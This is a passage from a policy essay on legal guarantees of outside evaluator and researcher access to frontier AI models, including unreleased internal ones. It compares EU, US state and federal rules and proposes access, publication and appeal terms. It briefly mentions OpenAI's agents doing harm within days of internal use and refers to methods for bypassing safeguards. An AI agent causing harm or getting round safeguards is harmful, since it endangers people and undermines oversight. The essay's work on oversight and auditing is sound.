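This power belongs to the regulator, so a university group can't invoke it, although its members might serve as appointed experts. The Act also has a gap for unreleased models, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Anthropic's Model 2, which the company didn't plan to release, might fall outside that definition.

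The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, contain a counterargument. They exempt a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others. A model that writes much of the code for the next commercial model arguably falls outside this exemption. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, nobody can count on Article 92 to cover models that never leave the company.

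### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) is much more specific about outside evaluators. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's obligations but can do so in other ways.

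Before releasing a model with systemic risk, signatories to the Code must test it themselves and have qualified independent evaluators test it too. The evaluators should get enough computing power, engineering support, information and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable in most cases. Evaluators should also get, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, token probabilities, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

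The Code covers scaffolds too. Its rules on elicitation require tests to match both what relevant attackers could get out of the model and how the model is expected to be used, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools. An evaluator could use this to object to a test that used a poor scaffold. But an equivalent scaffold need not be the developer's own, so the Code gives evaluators no clear claim to a private internal system.

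How much access the Code requires depends on the word "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match their access level AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. A company could try to satisfy the Code with AL1, but one of the Code's recitals says that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art. Under this mapping, evaluators could therefore often argue for AL2, which gives limited access to a model's internals, such as token probabilities.

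There are two exceptions. A company needs no outside evaluators for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It may also go ahead if it searched early and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The Code's example of an early search is a public call lasting 20 business days. The call and another 20 business days of testing would take eight weeks, about the time between Anthropic's last two releases. A company releasing models at that pace would have to start looking almost as soon as its previous model was out.

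Signatories must complete a full assessment, including outside tests, before they put a model on the market. They must also run lighter checks during development, but those don't have to follow the rules on outside evaluators. This timing leaves the same gap as the Act, because a company that never plans to sell a model may never have to let an outsider test it.

The Code's most generous access terms apply after a model's release. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for judging applications and may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

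That ban on retaliation resembles the "safe harbour" that more than 100 researchers requested in an open letter to AI companies in March 2024. They wanted the companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith. Such a promise protects researchers who already have access, but it doesn't give access to anyone else. The Code does provide for access, but the company still picks the evaluators and can argue that two or three are enough.

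### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are mainly transparency laws. They require large developers to publish safety frameworks and explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither state requires independent audits. A company that made very little use of third parties could meet the disclosure requirement by saying so.

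The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further. From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, which include managing risks from internal use. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

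The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The law doesn't mention models, checkpoints or scaffolds. An auditor could argue that it needs to run an internal model to check whether a safeguard works, but a company could reply that its test records are enough. The company may also require on-site review and forbid the auditor from taking notes or removing material.

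Other researchers get a high-level summary and a redacted report. The law exempts the full audit from public records requests, along with the summaries of internal-use risks that companies must send the state. Only the attorney general can sue over violations.

The Illinois law's definition of "deploy" makes voluntary access easier. Companies must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, but giving a third party a model mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. A company can therefore share an unreleased model with researchers without publishing that report first.

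Federal policy remains mostly voluntary. A June 2026 executive order directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency will decide which models count as "covered frontier models" (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). The White House also wrote a framework for vetting models before release but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026), so outside researchers can't read its terms or use them to claim a place in the process.

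The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no testing method. The auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as the company intended, so a company that set modest aims for them could still get a good assessment. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Its text leaves open whether Congress should later turn the steps into law.

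The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, would do something similar by statute. The federal government would license verification organisations, and large developers would hire them for audits (DLA Piper, 2026). Licensing could keep out incompetent auditors, but developers would still choose among the licensed ones.

| Rule | Who gets access | What the developer owes | Models used only in-house |
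| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and its experts | Access on request, backed by fines | Legally uncertain |
| EU Code, before release | Evaluators the developer appoints | Adequate access, information, time and computing | Not covered unless headed for the market |
| EU Code, after release | Evaluators the developer selects under published criteria | Free access, including to a version with minimal safeguards | Not covered |
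| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nobody | A description of how it uses third parties | No access |
| SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The audit covers policies on internal use, but the law doesn't mention access to models |
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator the developer works with | A voluntary assessment of its controls | Not specified |

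None of these rules helps people who want to use an unreleased model for their own safety research. An audit duty can't be extended to cover them, because auditors get access only to check whether the company complied.

### The right to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a claim to data access that a company can't simply decline. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed the project's funding and can protect the data. The project must study systemic risks in the EU or the platforms' measures against them, and the results must be free to read.

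If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.

Parliament and the member states adopted the law in October 2022, but researchers couldn't apply for non-public data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The regulator may take up to 80 working days (16 weeks) to decide whether to send a request to the platform. At its recent pace, Anthropic could release two new models in that time.

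Platforms also resisted the same article's simpler duty to let researchers study data that is already public. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access so burdensome that researchers often got incomplete or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The right was clear and backed by fines, but it still took years to enforce, even though the companies only had to share information about services they were already running.

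AI models differ from platform data in ways that affect a guarantee of access. An agent with reduced safeguards can break into computers, a danger that stolen posts don't pose, though they can violate people's privacy. An unreleased model may be obsolete by the time a regulator approves the project, while old posts remain useful for research. Each query to a model also uses scarce computing power, so a right to unlimited use could cost a developer far more than a right to a dataset.

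The platforms law also relies on the public already using the service. A European regulator has a weaker claim over a model that runs only on American servers and that nobody in Europe can buy. For evaluators, the comparison still supports an independent gatekeeper and a short list of grounds for refusal. Researchers who want to use a model as a tool have a claim closer to an astronomer's application for time on a large telescope, and the comparison offers them little support because Article 40 doesn't let anyone use a platform's software for unrelated work.

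### Proposed standards

AEF-1 requires evaluators to have "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics they are testing, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. They point out that AEF-1 and the EU Code don't say concretely when each kind of access is necessary. A minimum standard like this could help an evaluator turn down an inadequate offer, but it can't oblige a company to offer access.

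*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit deserves. It recommends AAL-1, the best existing practice in January 2026, as a baseline for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 for the leading companies in the near term. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important.

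These levels measure something different from AL1 to AL3. An evaluator could have full white-box access to one model and still learn nothing about the company's other models, so the audit would be weak. The paper also proposes that audit findings expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. That would suit AI better than Illinois's annual cycle, because a report on a spring model may have little bearing on the one staff are using in autumn.

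### Who would qualify, and who would decide

A guarantee needs someone other than the developer to decide who gets access. The regulator could approve teams in advance for two years at a time, after checking their competence, independence and security. When a new model appeared, an approved team would need only a quick decision on its project. This would avoid most of the delay under the platforms law, but it would require expert staff. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit alone.

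Approval in advance could easily favour insiders, because experience with unreleased models is hard to get without access to them. The EU Code's suggested qualifications are fairly open, since three years of relevant work can replace a doctorate. A law could go further by reserving some places for first-time teams, publishing the reasons for rejections and limiting how often one organisation may examine the same company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors", which could withdraw accreditation from groups that did poor work.

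Evaluators and research users should have separate entitlements. Evaluators look for dangers that could affect everyone, which justifies free access and versions with fewer safeguards. Research users could work with the ordinary safeguards on and pay their computing costs. Their right would be harder to defend politically, because it would make a company serve outsiders whose projects may have nothing to do with its own risks. The best reason to grant it is that safety work outside the labs might otherwise fall far behind.

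### Which models, and when

A right of access that begins at release would miss unreleased models, which matter most here. The right could instead begin when a company's staff start using a model for ordinary work, with approved evaluators getting access immediately and research users 30 days later. The law would have to treat successive checkpoints from one training run as a single model. Otherwise a company could replace its internal model every 29 days and never have to give research users access.

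Outside testing needn't cause the delay developers would object to, if it runs alongside internal use and the company doesn't have to wait for the results. But a dangerous model could do harm in the meantime, as OpenAI's agents did within days. A law could therefore require outside tests before wide internal use, but only for models that cross a danger threshold, such as a serious ability to carry out cyberattacks. This would delay the models for which delay is easiest to justify.

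The regulator would also need to know that the model exists. Developers would have to privately report each model, including its size and main uses, when their staff began using it. Illinois already requires regular summaries of risks from internal use, so requiring these reports would be a modest extension.

### Scaffolds, depth and budget

The guarantee should name scaffolds, because a developer could otherwise comply by handing over a bare model. Evaluators who assess internal risks should be able to run the model in the scaffold that staff use, on the company's own machines if necessary. They should also be free to use their own scaffolds. Research users could make do with a good public scaffold and documentation of the model's quirks.

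A fixed list of access methods would soon be out of date, and vague wording such as "appropriate" would invite argument. A law could instead make AL2 the default for evaluators and add Apollo Research's parity rule, under which evaluators get whatever the company's own testers relied on. Evaluators who wanted deeper access would have to explain which claim they couldn't check without it. To refuse, the developer would have to show that a less revealing method would answer the same question.

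If a law lists tests, companies will train for them and auditors will tick them off. Illinois has a related weakness because the developer writes the framework it is audited against, and a vague promise is easy to keep. Letting approved teams choose their own questions would make the testing less predictable, but it would not make staff candid. Anthropic's employees might tell a compulsory inspector less than they tell METR, so a law should set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more.

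A guarantee needs to cap the free computing a developer must provide. If the cap were 0.5% of annual revenue, with usage valued at public prices, the smallest company covered by the Illinois law would owe evaluators at most $2.5 million of usage a year, enough for about 165 agent tests at $15,000 each. The Code's 20 business days is a reasonable minimum for an evaluation, but a research user would need about a year of access, with the right to move to newer models as staff do.

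### Publication and security

The law should give evaluators the right to publish their conclusions and should limit redactions to categories it lists. Evaluators should also be able to say when a redaction hides important evidence. The Code's limit of 30 business days is six weeks, so a finding about one model could appear just before the next model replaces it. Ten business days would be enough for a company to check most reports for secrets. Publication of a working method for bypassing safeguards might have to wait longer, until the company has fixed the flaw. A public notice at the start of each evaluation would let readers see when a report was never published.

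In return, approved teams would accept security duties, including limits on what they may store and prompt reporting of breaches. Developers could abuse these duties too. A company that applied the Illinois protocols in full could make an audit useless, because an evaluator who may not take notes can hardly analyse thousands of transcripts. A fairer rule would let developers hold evaluators to the same security requirements as their own staff doing the same work, and make them justify anything stricter.

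### Refusal and appeal

A developer should be able to refuse access only on listed grounds, such as a specific security threat, a conflict of interest or a lack of capacity that the regulator can verify. As with platform data, a developer that refuses should have to propose an alternative. For instance, a company that didn't want to reveal its architecture could run an evaluator's analysis itself while the evaluator watched. The regulator would decide within ten working days, and the evaluator could use a basic interface in the meantime. Either side could then appeal to a court. Because a leak can't be undone, deeper access should wait until the appeal is decided.

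Refusals on national security grounds are harder to check, because the government can keep its reasons secret. A company shouldn't be able to invoke national security alone. The law could require a public authority to issue a written order that covers a particular model or ability and expires after, say, 90 days. Even then, a European right might not secure access to an American model. US policy probably kept Mythos 5.1 from British testers, and a company can't obey a European order to share a model if its own government forbids it, so the governments would have to reach an agreement.

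Fines also have to be large enough to deter violations. Illinois can fine a company at most $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company it covers and trivial for the largest. Fines set as a percentage of revenue, as in the EU, would deter companies of any size.

In the United States, a guarantee would also face a constitutional objection. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California took growers' property by making them admit union organisers to their land. AI companies could make the same argument against a law that sent private researchers into their offices, and could add that trade secrets are property too. Remote access might be easier to defend. The court also left room for government health and safety inspections, and for access as a condition of a licence or other benefit. An American guarantee would therefore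 be legally safer if the researchers worked for a public inspector, or if Congress made access a condition of a licence to train the largest models.
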